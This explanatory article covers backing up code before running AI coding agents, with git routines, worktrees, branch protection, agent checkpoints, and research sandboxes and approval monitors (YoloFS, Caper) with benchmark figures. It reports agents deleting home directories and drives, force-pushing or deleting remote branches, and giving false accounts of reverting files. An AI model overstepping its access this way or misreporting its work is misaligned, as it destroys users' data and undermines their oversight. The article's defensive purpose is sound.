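Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` or the home directory. The check correctly identified both as dangerous. But the test's clean-up step used the same variable name as the test itself. That variable contained the path of the home directory, so the clean-up step deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process, but not in time.

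Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed to the accident. That is a guess, since nobody knows whether Fable would have noticed the reused name.

Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from git, the agents' session logs and Nix, a tool that can rebuild a computer's software from written instructions. The same deletion could have erased any repository inside the home directory, including its `.git` folder, so the git copies presumably came from remotes or from folders that the command hadn't reached when he stopped it.

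The two accidents had much the same cause, an agent-written script that deleted the wrong files. Guillemot fared better because enough of his work also existed elsewhere. He still had to piece it together from several sources, which is slower than restoring a backup and depends more on luck.

### What a push leaves out

If the project folder is lost, the developer can restore the work from GitHub only up to the last commit they pushed. Suppose they pushed Monday's commit but not Tuesday's, and the bookings folder disappears on Wednesday. They can recover the project as it was in Monday's commit, but GitHub has no copy of Tuesday's.

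By default, `git push` sends only the current branch. If the developer has an unfinished payment page on another branch, its commits stay on the laptop until someone pushes that branch too. Stashes also stay on the laptop. If a developer runs `git stash` to clean the working tree before starting the agent, git saves the unfinished edits in `.git`. A hard reset won't affect them there, but deleting the project folder will delete them too.

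A push doesn't copy the reflog either. A fresh clone has the commits on the remote's branches but no record of where `HEAD` used to be on the old laptop. If the agent drops Tuesday's commit and later deletes the folder, the developer can't recover that commit from GitHub.

A push also leaves out everything that isn't in a commit: staged and unstaged edits, untracked files, and ignored files such as `dev.db` and `.env`. It often makes sense to keep ignored files out of git, since a database may be large and a password file shouldn't be on GitHub, but they then need a separate backup.

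Data outside the repository needs a backup too. Lautier, in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, describes an American mortgage seller who let Claude Code work overnight with its permission checks switched off. On the night of 6 October 2026, a malformed command deleted everything on his C drive. He recovered 98% of the files because a storage device on his network copied the whole computer every evening.

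### A remote that the agent can overwrite

An ordinary push can't remove old commits from a branch. If the agent deletes half the project, commits the result and pushes it, Monday's commit is still on GitHub, one step back in the history. Syncing a folder to another computer gives weaker protection, because a program that copies every change also copies deletions.

Git normally rejects a push unless the new commit builds on the latest commit in the remote branch. This blocks a push after someone has rewritten history, for example by resetting `main` to an older commit and continuing from there. An agent trying to finish its task can easily bypass the rejection by adding `--force`. The remote branch then points to the agent's commit and no longer includes any commits missing from the agent's version.

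The last row of the table assumes that the agent forces GitHub's `main` back to the commit before Monday's. Nothing changes on the laptop, so pushing again repairs the damage. But if the agent also deletes the bookings folder before anyone notices, the laptop's copy of Monday's commit is lost too. GitHub's servers may still have the commit as a dangling object, but the developer has no reflog to find it with and can't control when GitHub deletes it.

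When several people share a branch, a forced push can also overwrite a colleague's work. *The Git Disaster Recovery Guide* by grokdatum lists this among its disasters. A safer option, `--force-with-lease`, makes git reject the push if the remote branch has changed since the local repository last updated its record of that branch. This protects commits a colleague has just pushed, but not the developer's own earlier commits, because that record already includes them.

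An agent with the developer's login can also delete a remote branch, as in the incident from Anthropic's log. A remote that the agent can change still protects against a failed disk or a stray deletion script, because neither involves GitHub. It protects much less well against an agent that misunderstands what to do with the branches. To guard against that, the developer needs a copy that the agent's login can't change, such as a colleague's clone or a second remote with a separate password.

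## How should work be committed and pushed before the agent starts?

On the evening before the agent starts, the bookings project has three hours of edits to `app.py` and the new script `import_csv.py` that still need to go into git. Git ignores `dev.db` and `.env`, so those files need copies elsewhere. Saving all four takes a few minutes. Testing the copies takes longer, but once per project is usually enough unless someone changes what git ignores.

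### Finding unsaved work

The developer starts with four commands that change nothing:

```
git status --short --ignored
git diff
git stash list
git log --branches --not --remotes --oneline
```

In the bookings folder, `git status` prints this:

```
 M app.py
?? import_csv.py
!! .env
!! dev.db
```

`M` marks a changed file, `??` an untracked one and `!!` an ignored one. Without `--ignored`, the last two lines would be missing. `git diff` shows the edits to `app.py` line by line. `git stash list` shows edits that the developer set aside and may have forgotten. The `git log` command lists commits on local branches that, according to the laptop's records, are not on any remote.

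The developer has to decide whether to commit each untracked file. The import script is part of the program, so it goes into the commit. A spreadsheet of real customers' phone numbers should not go to GitHub, so the developer would add its name to `.gitignore` and back it up separately. Ignored files are worth backing up if they would take a long time to replace. Downloaded packages can be restored with one command, but retyping the appointments in `dev.db` would take an afternoon.

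### Committing to a separate branch

```
git switch -c wip/before-agent
git add app.py import_csv.py
git diff --cached
git commit -m "WIP: date fixes and CSV import"
git tag agent-start
```

`git switch -c` creates a branch and carries the uncommitted edits over to it. The half-finished work then stays off `main`, which other people or a live website may depend on. The `agent-start` tag keeps pointing to the same commit, even as the branch moves forward with each new one.

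Naming each file in `git add` is slower but safer than `git add .`, which stages everything that git doesn't ignore. If `.gitignore` lists only `.env`, `git add .` would stage a copy named `.env.backup`, including the password in it. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises against `git add .` for this reason, and also against `git commit -a`. It recommends reading `git diff --cached`, which shows exactly what the next commit will change.

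People overlook things in long diffs, so GitHub also suggests a scanner such as gitleaks, which can look for passwords and keys before each commit. Unfinished code sometimes fails a project's other automatic pre-commit checks. Adding `--no-verify` to the commit command skips those checks, but it also skips the scanner if that runs as a pre-commit check too.

If the developer notices a password just after committing and hasn't pushed, they can undo the commit with a command Willison gives, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. It removes the last commit from the branch and leaves the files as they are. The developer can then unstage the file containing the password and commit again.

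### Pushing, and checking that the push arrived

A push sends every commit that the remote lacks, not only the newest. If the developer committed a password on Tuesday and deleted it on Wednesday, the current files look clean, but Tuesday's commit still contains it. `git log -p origin/main..HEAD` shows the contents of all the commits that are about to leave the laptop, one at a time. Then the developer pushes and checks:

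```
git push origin wip/before-agent agent-start
git rev-parse HEAD
git ls-remote origin wip/before-agent
```

Naming the remote and the branch in the push command makes it clear where the commits will go. According to Git's documentation, `git push origin main` sends the local `main` branch to the branch of the same name on `origin`, the usual name for the main remote. With `git push` alone, the destination depends on the repository's settings.

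`git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash of the current local commit. `git ls-remote` queries the remote and prints the commit hash of each branch. If the remote branch's hash matches the local one, GitHub has the commit. `git status` is weaker evidence because it compares the branch with the laptop's record of the remote.

Matching hashes don't prove that the commit contains everything the program needs. For that, the developer makes a fresh copy in another folder:

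```
git clone --branch wip/before-agent <address> ../bookings-restore
```

The address has to be the one on GitHub, because cloning from the local folder would test the laptop's copy, which is the one at risk. The developer then installs the project's packages in the new folder, copies in `dev.db` and `.env`, and runs the tests. Some tests in the bookings project were already failing, so the restore has succeeded if the same tests fail for the same reasons. If the program can't find one of its own files, `.gitignore` probably excludes something it shouldn't.

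### Copying what git should not hold

Copying a database file while a program is writing to it can produce a damaged copy. If `dev.db` is an SQLite database, a common format that keeps all its data in one file, SQLite's own backup command avoids the problem:

```
sqlite3 dev.db ".backup '/Volumes/Backup/dev-2026-10-07.db'"
```

For a PostgreSQL database, `pg_dump` can make the backup. The date in the name keeps tomorrow's backup from overwriting today's, in case the agent has damaged the data and nobody has noticed. The copy should be stored outside the project folder, preferably on a drive that the developer unplugs before the session. The developer can test the copy by opening it and counting the appointments.

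If the database holds only made-up sample data, the developer can also write the whole database to a text file with `sqlite3 dev.db .dump > seed.sql` and commit that file. This would be a mistake if the database contained real customer data.

A second `.env` file on the same disk gives the agent another place to find the live password, which it shouldn't have at all. It is safer to store the values in a password manager and commit a `.env.example` file that lists only the setting names. For teams, GitHub suggests a secret management service that supplies the values when the program runs.

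### A branch, a worktree or a clone

The agent should work somewhere other than `wip/before-agent`, so its commits don't mix with the developer's. The simplest choice is another branch in the same folder, but the agent then edits the same files the developer has open and can access `dev.db`.

A worktree is a second folder attached to the same repository, with a different branch in it:

```
git worktree add -b agent/fix-dates ../bookings-agent wip/before-agent
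```

The developer can keep working in `bookings` while the agent edits its own copies in `bookings-agent`. But according to Git's manual, the new worktree shares everything with the original repository except a few items such as `HEAD` and the staging area. Both folders use the same branches and stashes, so an agent that runs `git stash clear` in its worktree also deletes the developer's stashes. If somebody deletes the original `bookings` folder, the worktree keeps its files but loses its history.

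A separate clone has its own `.git`, so the developer's repository is unaffected if the agent deletes every branch in the clone. The developer should clone from GitHub here as well, because a local clone made with `--shared` uses objects stored in the original repository instead of copying them.

| | Branch in the same folder | Worktree | Clone from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Shared with the developer | Separate | Separate |
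| Commits, branches and stashes | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| `dev.db` and `.env` | Present | Absent unless copied | Absent unless copied |
| Loss if the agent deletes its folder | All local work, including `.git` | The agent's uncommitted work | The agent's unpushed work |

None of the three is a sandbox, so a command with the wrong path can still change files in `bookings` from any folder. When Claude Code works in a worktree, Anthropic blocks Claude Code's editing tools from changing the main folder and also blocks git commands that point there. Claude Code doesn't track which files other shell commands write, so `cp` can still overwrite the developer's `app.py`.

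The coding agents can create worktrees themselves, but their defaults may surprise people. `claude --worktree fix-dates` normally starts from the remote's default branch, which is `main` in the bookings project. The developer pushed the evening's edits to another branch, so the new worktree won't contain them. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` makes Claude Code start from the developer's current commit.

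Claude Code also copies any ignored files that developers list in `.worktreeinclude` into each new worktree. This is convenient for harmless settings, but listing `.env` would give every session the live database password. When a session ends with work still in its worktree, Claude Code asks whether to keep or remove the worktree, and removing it deletes both the folder and the branch.

OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes a different arrangement in the Codex app, which creates a worktree from whichever branch the developer picks and applies any uncommitted changes. The worktree has a detached `HEAD`, so new commits don't belong to any branch until the developer clicks a button to create one. The app keeps the 15 most recent worktrees by default and saves a snapshot before deleting an older one. Moving a conversation between the worktree and the main folder doesn't move ignored files.

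### Reviewing the changes and going back

When the agent finishes, the developer runs these commands in the agent's folder:

```
git status
git diff --stat agent-start
git diff agent-start
```

`git diff --stat` lists the changed files and the number of lines added and removed in each, so a file unrelated to dates is easy to spot. The full diff covers tracked files, whether or not the agent has committed its changes. New files that the agent hasn't added to git appear only in `git status`. Neither command shows changes to `dev.db` or to anything outside the repository.

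Espressif tells developers to check that every changed file belongs to the task and that the changes include no credentials or build products. It also suggests asking the agent to list any unrelated changes, while explicitly telling it not to stage or commit anything. Codex has a `/review` command that can examine uncommitted changes or compare a branch with its base. These are useful second checks, but an agent's account of its own changes can be wrong, as the user with the falsely reverted configuration file found.

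If only one file is bad, `git restore --source=agent-start app.py` brings back the earlier version. To abandon everything in a worktree, the developer can run `git worktree remove ../bookings-agent` from the main folder. The command fails if the worktree contains uncommitted changes or untracked files, which gives the developer a chance to review them first. `git branch -D agent/fix-dates` then deletes the branch.

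If the agent worked in the developer's own folder, it is best to commit its changes to its branch before switching away, in case some are useful. `git switch wip/before-agent` then returns to the developer's version. `git reset --hard agent-start` is quicker, but it discards the agent's edits and anything the developer has typed since the earlier commit. That commit still makes the command much less dangerous than usual.

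Once the agent's commit is on a shared branch, `git revert <hash>` is the better way to undo it. It adds a new commit that reverses the old one, so nobody has to rewrite history or force-push. It can't restore the ignored database, which has to come from the dated copy.

### When a push itself causes harm

**If a secret reaches the remote**, the developer should cancel the password or key and issue a new one before doing anything else. Deleting the file in a later commit leaves the secret in the history, and rewriting the history may not remove every copy. GitHub warns that the old commit can survive in other people's clones, forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), pull requests and cached pages. A colleague with an old clone can also bring the secret back with an ordinary pull and push.

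GitHub says that revoking a committed secret may be enough, without rewriting the repository's history. Rewriting is more worthwhile for data that nobody can replace, such as customers' addresses. It involves force-pushing every affected branch and turning off any protection against force pushes, so it is a poor task for an unsupervised agent.

Pushing can start a deployment, because many hosting services publish a website whenever a particular branch changes, and some build a preview for every branch. The developer should check those settings before the first push. Poehnelt (2026), in *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, suggests adding `[skip ci]` to an agent's commit messages where appropriate. Many services that run jobs after a push will skip them if the commit message contains this text, but not all do.

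A second remote with no hosting service connected to it avoids the problem altogether:

```
git remote add backup <address>
git push backup wip/before-agent agent-start
```

If an unwanted version has already gone live, the developer can publish the previous one again, but that won't undo a database migration that ran during the deployment.

**Unfinished work can land on a shared branch.** *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* describes such a case, from a developer who runs Claude Code in containers. The developer's script, `git-wtadd`, created a worktree with a new branch, `feature-x`, based on `origin/main`. Git recorded `main` as the upstream of `feature-x`, which is the remote branch that `feature-x` was connected to. A push from the worktree then silently went to `main`.

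The push went through GitKraken, a visual git program the developer uses. The post doesn't say that the agent started it, and it seems more likely that the developer clicked a button. It's also unclear whether the push reached main. The text says it "ended up on main", but a heading says it nearly did.

The command line would probably have stopped the push, because Git by default aborts a plain push if the upstream branch has a different name from the local one. The developer acknowledges that the command line warns about the mismatch, and reported to GitKraken that its client does not.

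The developer changed the script to compare the two names and remove the upstream setting if they differ. A plain `git push` from the new branch then fails until somebody specifies a destination. Anyone with existing worktrees can run `git branch -vv` to look for a feature branch whose upstream is `origin/main`, and `git branch --unset-upstream` to remove that setting.

According to git's manual, creating the branch with `--no-track` also avoids this problem. Without that option, a new branch automatically gets an upstream when it starts from the laptop's record of a remote branch, such as `origin/main`. The worktree command for the bookings project starts from a local branch, so it doesn't have this problem with git's default settings. If unfinished work does reach `main`, the remedy is `git revert` and a normal push, not a forced one.

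### Who may push during the session

If the agent can't push, it can't damage the remote, but its new work exists only on the laptop. Espressif advises against letting the agent push unless the developer asks it to. Entire's standing instruction is to push after each change, which backs up the work but puts the remote at risk. A developer can get most of both benefits by letting the agent push to its own branches and setting GitHub to block it from overwriting or deleting important ones.

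GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how to set this up. A protection rule applies to one branch or to all branches whose names match a pattern, such as `wip/*`. By default, it blocks forced pushes and branch deletion. It can also require a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a set number of approvals.

By default, branch protection rules don't apply to a repository's administrators, and a developer working alone is usually the administrator. An agent with the developer's login is therefore exempt too, unless the developer selects the setting that forbids bypassing. Even then, the agent can use an administrator's login to change the rule. GitHub's free plan offers protected branches only for public repositories, so protecting a branch in a private one requires a paid plan.

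On a private git server, two settings in the remote repository do a similar job for every branch:

```
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

The remote then rejects requests to delete a branch and pushes that would drop existing commits from one. This works only if the agent can't log in to the server and change the settings back.

Organizations can be stricter. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* for its software teams require a pull request with at least one approval, block forced pushes and deletions, and forbid bypassing the pull request.

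Giving the agent its own account solves the administrator problem. Poehnelt creates a second GitHub account for the agent, generates a separate login key, and adds the account as a collaborator only on selected repositories. The agent's commands then set environment variables, values that apply to a single command. `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` and similar variables put the agent's name on its commits, so `git log --author=my-bot` can find them. `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` makes the push use the agent's key.

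Only the key can restrict the agent's access, because a commit's author name is just text. Poehnelt uses a file of instructions to tell the agent about the bot's key, but the developer's own key is still on the disk. An agent that doesn't follow the instructions, or looks for another way to log in after an error, can therefore push as the developer. Poehnelt acknowledges that the "proper" approach is a sandbox without the real credentials, "but who has time for that?!" A container that holds only the bot's key would prevent the agent from pushing as the developer.

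### How often to commit and push

The recovery point is the latest moment to which the developer can restore the work. Suppose the developer pushes at 18:00, the agent starts immediately, and an accident happens at 21:40. The table shows the recovery point and how much work is lost for four routines.

| During the session | Agent ruins tracked files | Agent deletes the folder and `.git` |
|---|---|---|
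| No further commits | 18:00 (3 h 40 min lost) | 18:00 (3 h 40 min lost) |
| A commit every hour, no push | 21:00 (40 min lost) | 18:00 (3 h 40 min lost) |
| A commit every hour, a push every two hours | 21:00 (40 min lost) | 20:00 (1 h 40 min lost) |
| A commit and push every hour | 21:00 (40 min lost) | 21:00 (40 min lost) |

If the accident is equally likely at any moment, a developer who pushes every *T* minutes loses *T*/2 minutes of work on average and at most *T*. The average loss is 30 minutes with hourly pushes and seven and a half minutes with pushes every 15 minutes. The database can only be restored to its last copy, so if the developer copied `dev.db` at 17:50, any appointments entered after that are lost under all four routines.

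Losing the work done after 18:00 matters less, because most of it is the agent's and another run may be able to reproduce it. Skipping the push at 18:00 would also risk the three hours of edits to `app.py`, which took a person's time. If a developer does only one of these things, the push before the session matters most.

### What vendors and practitioners recommend

Practitioners tend to emphasize pushing more than vendors do. *Agentic Git Flow*, from a group at the American cancer research centre Fred Hutch, calls committing and pushing the most durable way to keep good work before an agent goes "off the rails". It also offers staging as a lighter option, though this leaves the work on the same disk. The group isn't worried about committing imperfect code, because the agent works on a separate branch and people review the pull request before merging it. The group then squashes the commits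 into one to keep the rough intermediate versions out of `main`.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* suggests that users "consider" git checkpoints. But for Codex's cloud service, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* tells users to push their code to GitHub first, because Codex clones the repository onto another machine. Tasks sent from a code editor can include the current local state. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends running three to five sessions at once, each in its own worktree, as a way to get more done.

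None of these guides cites a controlled trial comparing how much work developers lose with and without the routine, and it isn't clear whether anyone has run one. A developer can check whether a pushed commit can be restored by cloning the repository, but a trial could show how often people skip the routine when they are in a hurry, and whether having a backup makes them more willing to switch off the agent's other limits.

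## Can checkpoints and snapshots replace a pushed commit?

Several coding agents save restore points, called checkpoints, while they work. File systems and containers can also make snapshots, which preserve a whole folder, disk or container as it was at one moment. Checkpoints and snapshots can recover work that git never recorded, but neither is a good substitute for a push, because the copy is usually on the same disk as the original, where one bad command or a hardware failure can destroy both.

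### Checkpoints in five coding tools

Suppose the bookings developer skips the evening commit and asks Claude Code to fix the tests. Claude Code saves a checkpoint when it receives the prompt. It then changes `app.py` with its editing tool, alters a line of `import_csv.py` with the terminal command `sed`, and deletes `dev.db` with `rm`. The developer dislikes the result and runs `/rewind`.

`app.py` goes back to how it was before the prompt, including the three hours of uncommitted edits, which Git could not have restored. But `import_csv.py` keeps its altered line and `dev.db` stays deleted, because Claude Code's checkpoints track only the changes it makes with its own editing tools. Anthropic says that rewinding also skips files that are links to other files, and usually doesn't undo the edits of a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. Agents that developers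 build with Anthropic's toolkit have a similar limit. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, their checkpoints track only edits made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools.

The table compares the restore features of five products. "Unclear" marks points that a developer should test before relying on them.

| Product | What triggers a restore point | Where it is stored | Changes by shell commands | Untracked files | Files outside the project | How long it lasts |
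|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Every prompt | With the session's conversation | Not covered | Covered if the editing tools changed them | Unclear | 100 most recent per session, for about 30 days |
| Cursor | A prompt that leads to code changes | On the computer, separate from git | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Until automatic clean-up or deletion of the chat |
| Gemini CLI | Approval of a tool that changes files (off by default) | A second git repository in the home folder | Covered inside the project, if a checkpoint came first | Covered, but unclear for ignored files | Not covered | Unclear |
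| VS Code | Every request | Unclear | Not reversed | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Codex app | Deletion of a worktree that the app manages | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |

Gemini CLI has the broadest coverage of the five. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it commits the complete state of the project's files to a hidden git repository, separate from the developer's own, so restoring that state should also reverse later damage from shell commands inside the project. The developer has to switch the feature on, and it makes a checkpoint when they approve a tool that changes files. Google doesn't explain what happens if approvals are turned off, so this is worth checking before an unattended run.

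Cursor tells users that "Checkpoints are not version control" and recommends git for permanent history. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint in VS Code doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests or deployments.

On Cursor's support forum, the thread *Cursor 3* says that checkpoints work the same way in version 3 as before. They survive a restart, but Cursor deletes them along with the chat history, according to a reply in *Checkpoint storage question*. Cloud and background sessions, which a developer is least likely to be watching, have no restore button. *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is by design.

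Checkpoints can also be too far apart for an overnight run. Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code make one for each prompt or request, so eight hours of work from a single prompt may have only one restore point. If the agent makes a mistake at 3 a.m., going back to that point also discards the good edits from earlier in the night. Hourly commits let you go back to a point within an hour of the mistake and keep the edits made before it.

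The Codex app saves a snapshot before it deletes a worktree, which it does when the user archives the worktree's conversation or when there are too many worktrees. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex App Worktree Lifecycle* (2026) estimates that without these deletions, a team running 10 to 20 sessions a day would have a disk space problem within a week. If the user later reopens the conversation, OpenAI offers to restore the snapshot. The snapshots protect the agent's work from being lost when the app deletes a worktree, but they aren't a way to undo the agent's mistakes.

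Codex also had a more general undo feature at some point. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code, includes a change that introduced "ghost commits". Codex saved the current files as a commit that no branch pointed to, recorded its hash, and could later restore the files from it. In the forum thread *Creating snapshots of previous states*, one user recalls that OpenAI removed a restore feature because few people used it and it was hard to maintain. It's unclear whether Codex still makes ghost commits. Deleting the project's `.git` folder would delete them too.

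Restore features can also fail. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Cursor confirmed a bug in 2026 that kept its revert button from properly restoring files for some users. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor replied that checkpoints don't use those git commands and that another part of the program seemed to have run them by mistake. It expected the changes to be recoverable from the stash. A developer who had pushed a commit would have relied much less on the revert button or the stash.

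Some agents cover more shell commands. Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback* describes the Hermes agent, which makes a checkpoint before commands such as `rm`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. A list like this can't include every way to delete a file, since a short Python script can do it without `rm`. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent that records the working directory between turns, regardless of which commands it ran, and stores the copies in a separate git repository.

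### Snapshots of disks and containers

A file-system snapshot preserves everything in a folder or on a disk, whether or not git tracks it. In the bookings project, that would include `dev.db`, `.env`, the untracked script and `.git` itself. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, have snapshots built in. When a program changes a file, these file systems write the new data to a free part of the disk and leave the old data where it was. A snapshot keeps a reference to the old data, so it takes only a moment to create and uses little space until files change.

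*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out several drawbacks of snapshots. A developer whose disk uses a format that doesn't support them has to move the files first. Folder snapshots cover only the folders the developer chose in advance, and they mix the agent's changes with those of every other program. Rolling back a whole disk may also discard the developer's own recent work, so it is usually better to restore only the damaged files from the snapshot.

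Developers can snapshot a container in a similar way. A container starts from a read-only image and stores its changes in a writable layer on top, so saving that layer preserves the packages, settings and files the agent has changed. But developers often mount the project folder from the laptop, which makes the same files available inside and outside the container. Mounted files aren't in the writable layer, so a snapshot of the container can leave out the whole project.

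Local copies can also be lost in the accidents they are meant to guard against. Gemini CLI and Hermes both keep their hidden repositories in the home folder, so a command like the one that emptied Guillemot's home directory could delete the checkpoints along with the project. A read-only Btrfs snapshot is safer because ordinary delete commands fail on it, but an agent with administrator rights can still remove it. If the disk fails, the snapshot is lost with the original. A copy survives all of these accidents only if it is on separate hardware and the agent has no login that lets it change the copy.

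Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had caused harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Of those 207, 42% involved files outside the project, which most of the products' checkpoints don't cover. Where the outcome of recovery was known, 31% of cases were easy to repair, for example with `git checkout`, 29% took substantial effort, and in 40% some or all of the data was permanently lost. As with the GitHub complaints, people tend to report the worst accidents, so the 40% is probably too high for accidents in general.

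### YoloFS: holding changes back until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system for Linux, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes away from the real files until the user has reviewed them. Suppose the agent runs a script that edits `app.py` and deletes `dev.db`:

1. The harness passes the command to YoloFS, which runs it on a view of the disk that looks like the real one.
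2. YoloFS copies `app.py` and lets the script edit the copy. It marks `dev.db` as deleted in the agent's view, but the real file stays in place.
3. After the command, YoloFS makes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent decides that deleting the database was a mistake, it can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes. `yolo commit` applies them to the real files and `yolo abort` discards them. The agent can't run either command.

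Despite its name, `yolo commit` has nothing to do with git.

Once a command has read a secret, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS pauses a command that tries to open a sensitive file, such as the developer's login key, and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can also save the answer as a rule for later commands.

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted two files, and the agent found this odd and undid it. In the other three tasks, the agent left the damage in place. In one of them, a script copied the source code to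 another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal deployment. The real files were still safe in all three because the user hadn't yet accepted the changes.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, both the agent and the user might miss one bad deletion in a list of several hundred changed files.

YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

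### Caper: running the command before approving it

With YoloFS, the agent that ran a bad command has to notice the mistake. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give that job to a second model. They show why it's needed with the command `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete a program's built files and build them again. The project's `Makefile` determines what `make clean` deletes. In one project that might be only `build/`, which `make` then recreates, but in another it might be `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which project is in danger.

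Their system, Caper, finds out by running it:

1. Caper makes a snapshot of the container that holds the project.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network switched off, records what happens, and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
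4. A separate model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In the dangerous project, the report would list `src/` and `.git/` as deleted. The approver could then block the command, and Caper would restore both folders. In the harmless project, the command would already have finished, so the agent could continue without running it again.

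One recorded test resembles the risk to `dev.db`. A user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

### How Caper compared with other systems

Wu and colleagues ran Caper and six other systems on two benchmarks. They took the 682 tasks that need only a terminal from SABER, a benchmark of risky development tasks by Hu and colleagues. They also built YoloFS-Ext from the YoloFS test projects, with 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking a twin is always a mistake.

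CARE checks commands mainly against fixed rules. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge the text of a request or command. Claude Code's auto mode is Anthropic's permission classifier. In this test, it ran on the same OpenAI model that served as Caper's approver. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash in every row except the second. All figures are percentages.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | SABER: declined or paused safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
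|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 9.1 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| No approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 as agent | 52.7 | 31.9 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 2.9 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 13.6 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 16.9 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0 | 52.1 | 14.3 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 14.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
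| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 19.1 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

On SABER, Caper left harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six other systems and 19.7% with no approval. The gap was wider when a tool hid the harm, at 7.8% against 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. The fairest comparison is probably within Claude Code, because the agent, harness and approving model were the same. With Caper in place of the built-in classifier, 10.0% of SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% before. On YoloFS-Ext, the share was 6.9%, compared with 62.7%.

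On SABER, the choice of agent mattered about as much as Caper did. Switching from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GLM-5.3-Flash, with no approval in either case, reduced harm from 52.7% to 19.7%. The switch helped far less on YoloFS-Ext, where GLM-5.3-Flash still did harm in 71.6% of tasks. A better model can avoid writing a dangerous command, but that doesn't help much when the danger is inside a tool the user told it to run.

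Wu and colleagues also tested what the report of observed effects contributes. Without it, the same approver left harm in 17.6% of YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Running the command therefore helps mainly by letting the approver see that harmless commands are harmless. Developers who get constant false alarms are likely to switch the protection off. The method also needs a capable approver, since a weaker one left harm in 33.3% of tasks even with the report.

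Despite Caper's safety benefits, the agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with it (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%). With Caper, about a quarter of tasks ended without harm, finished work or a deliberate refusal, compared with about 14% without approval. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox when the approver allowed the command. Tasks averaged about ten decisions, so the delay was roughly half a minute per task. The cost per task rose from $0.006 to $0.019.

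Caper's lead is much smaller for the losses that a backup is meant to cover. On SABER tasks about destroying data, harm fell from 27.3% with no approval to 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. On tasks about destroying files, it fell from 14.9% to 10.6% with Caper and 8.5% with CARE. These gaps between systems are small enough to be chance. Caper's advantage was clearest for leaked information, where harm fell from 27.2% to 4.3%. Because about one data-destroying task in seven still ended in harm with Caper, a backup is still worth having.

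### Why YoloFS did no better than no approval on SABER

YoloFS left harm in 21.2% of SABER tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval. Wu and colleagues explain that YoloFS shows the agent the effects of a command only after it has run, and restoring the files can't recall a credential that the command has already sent.

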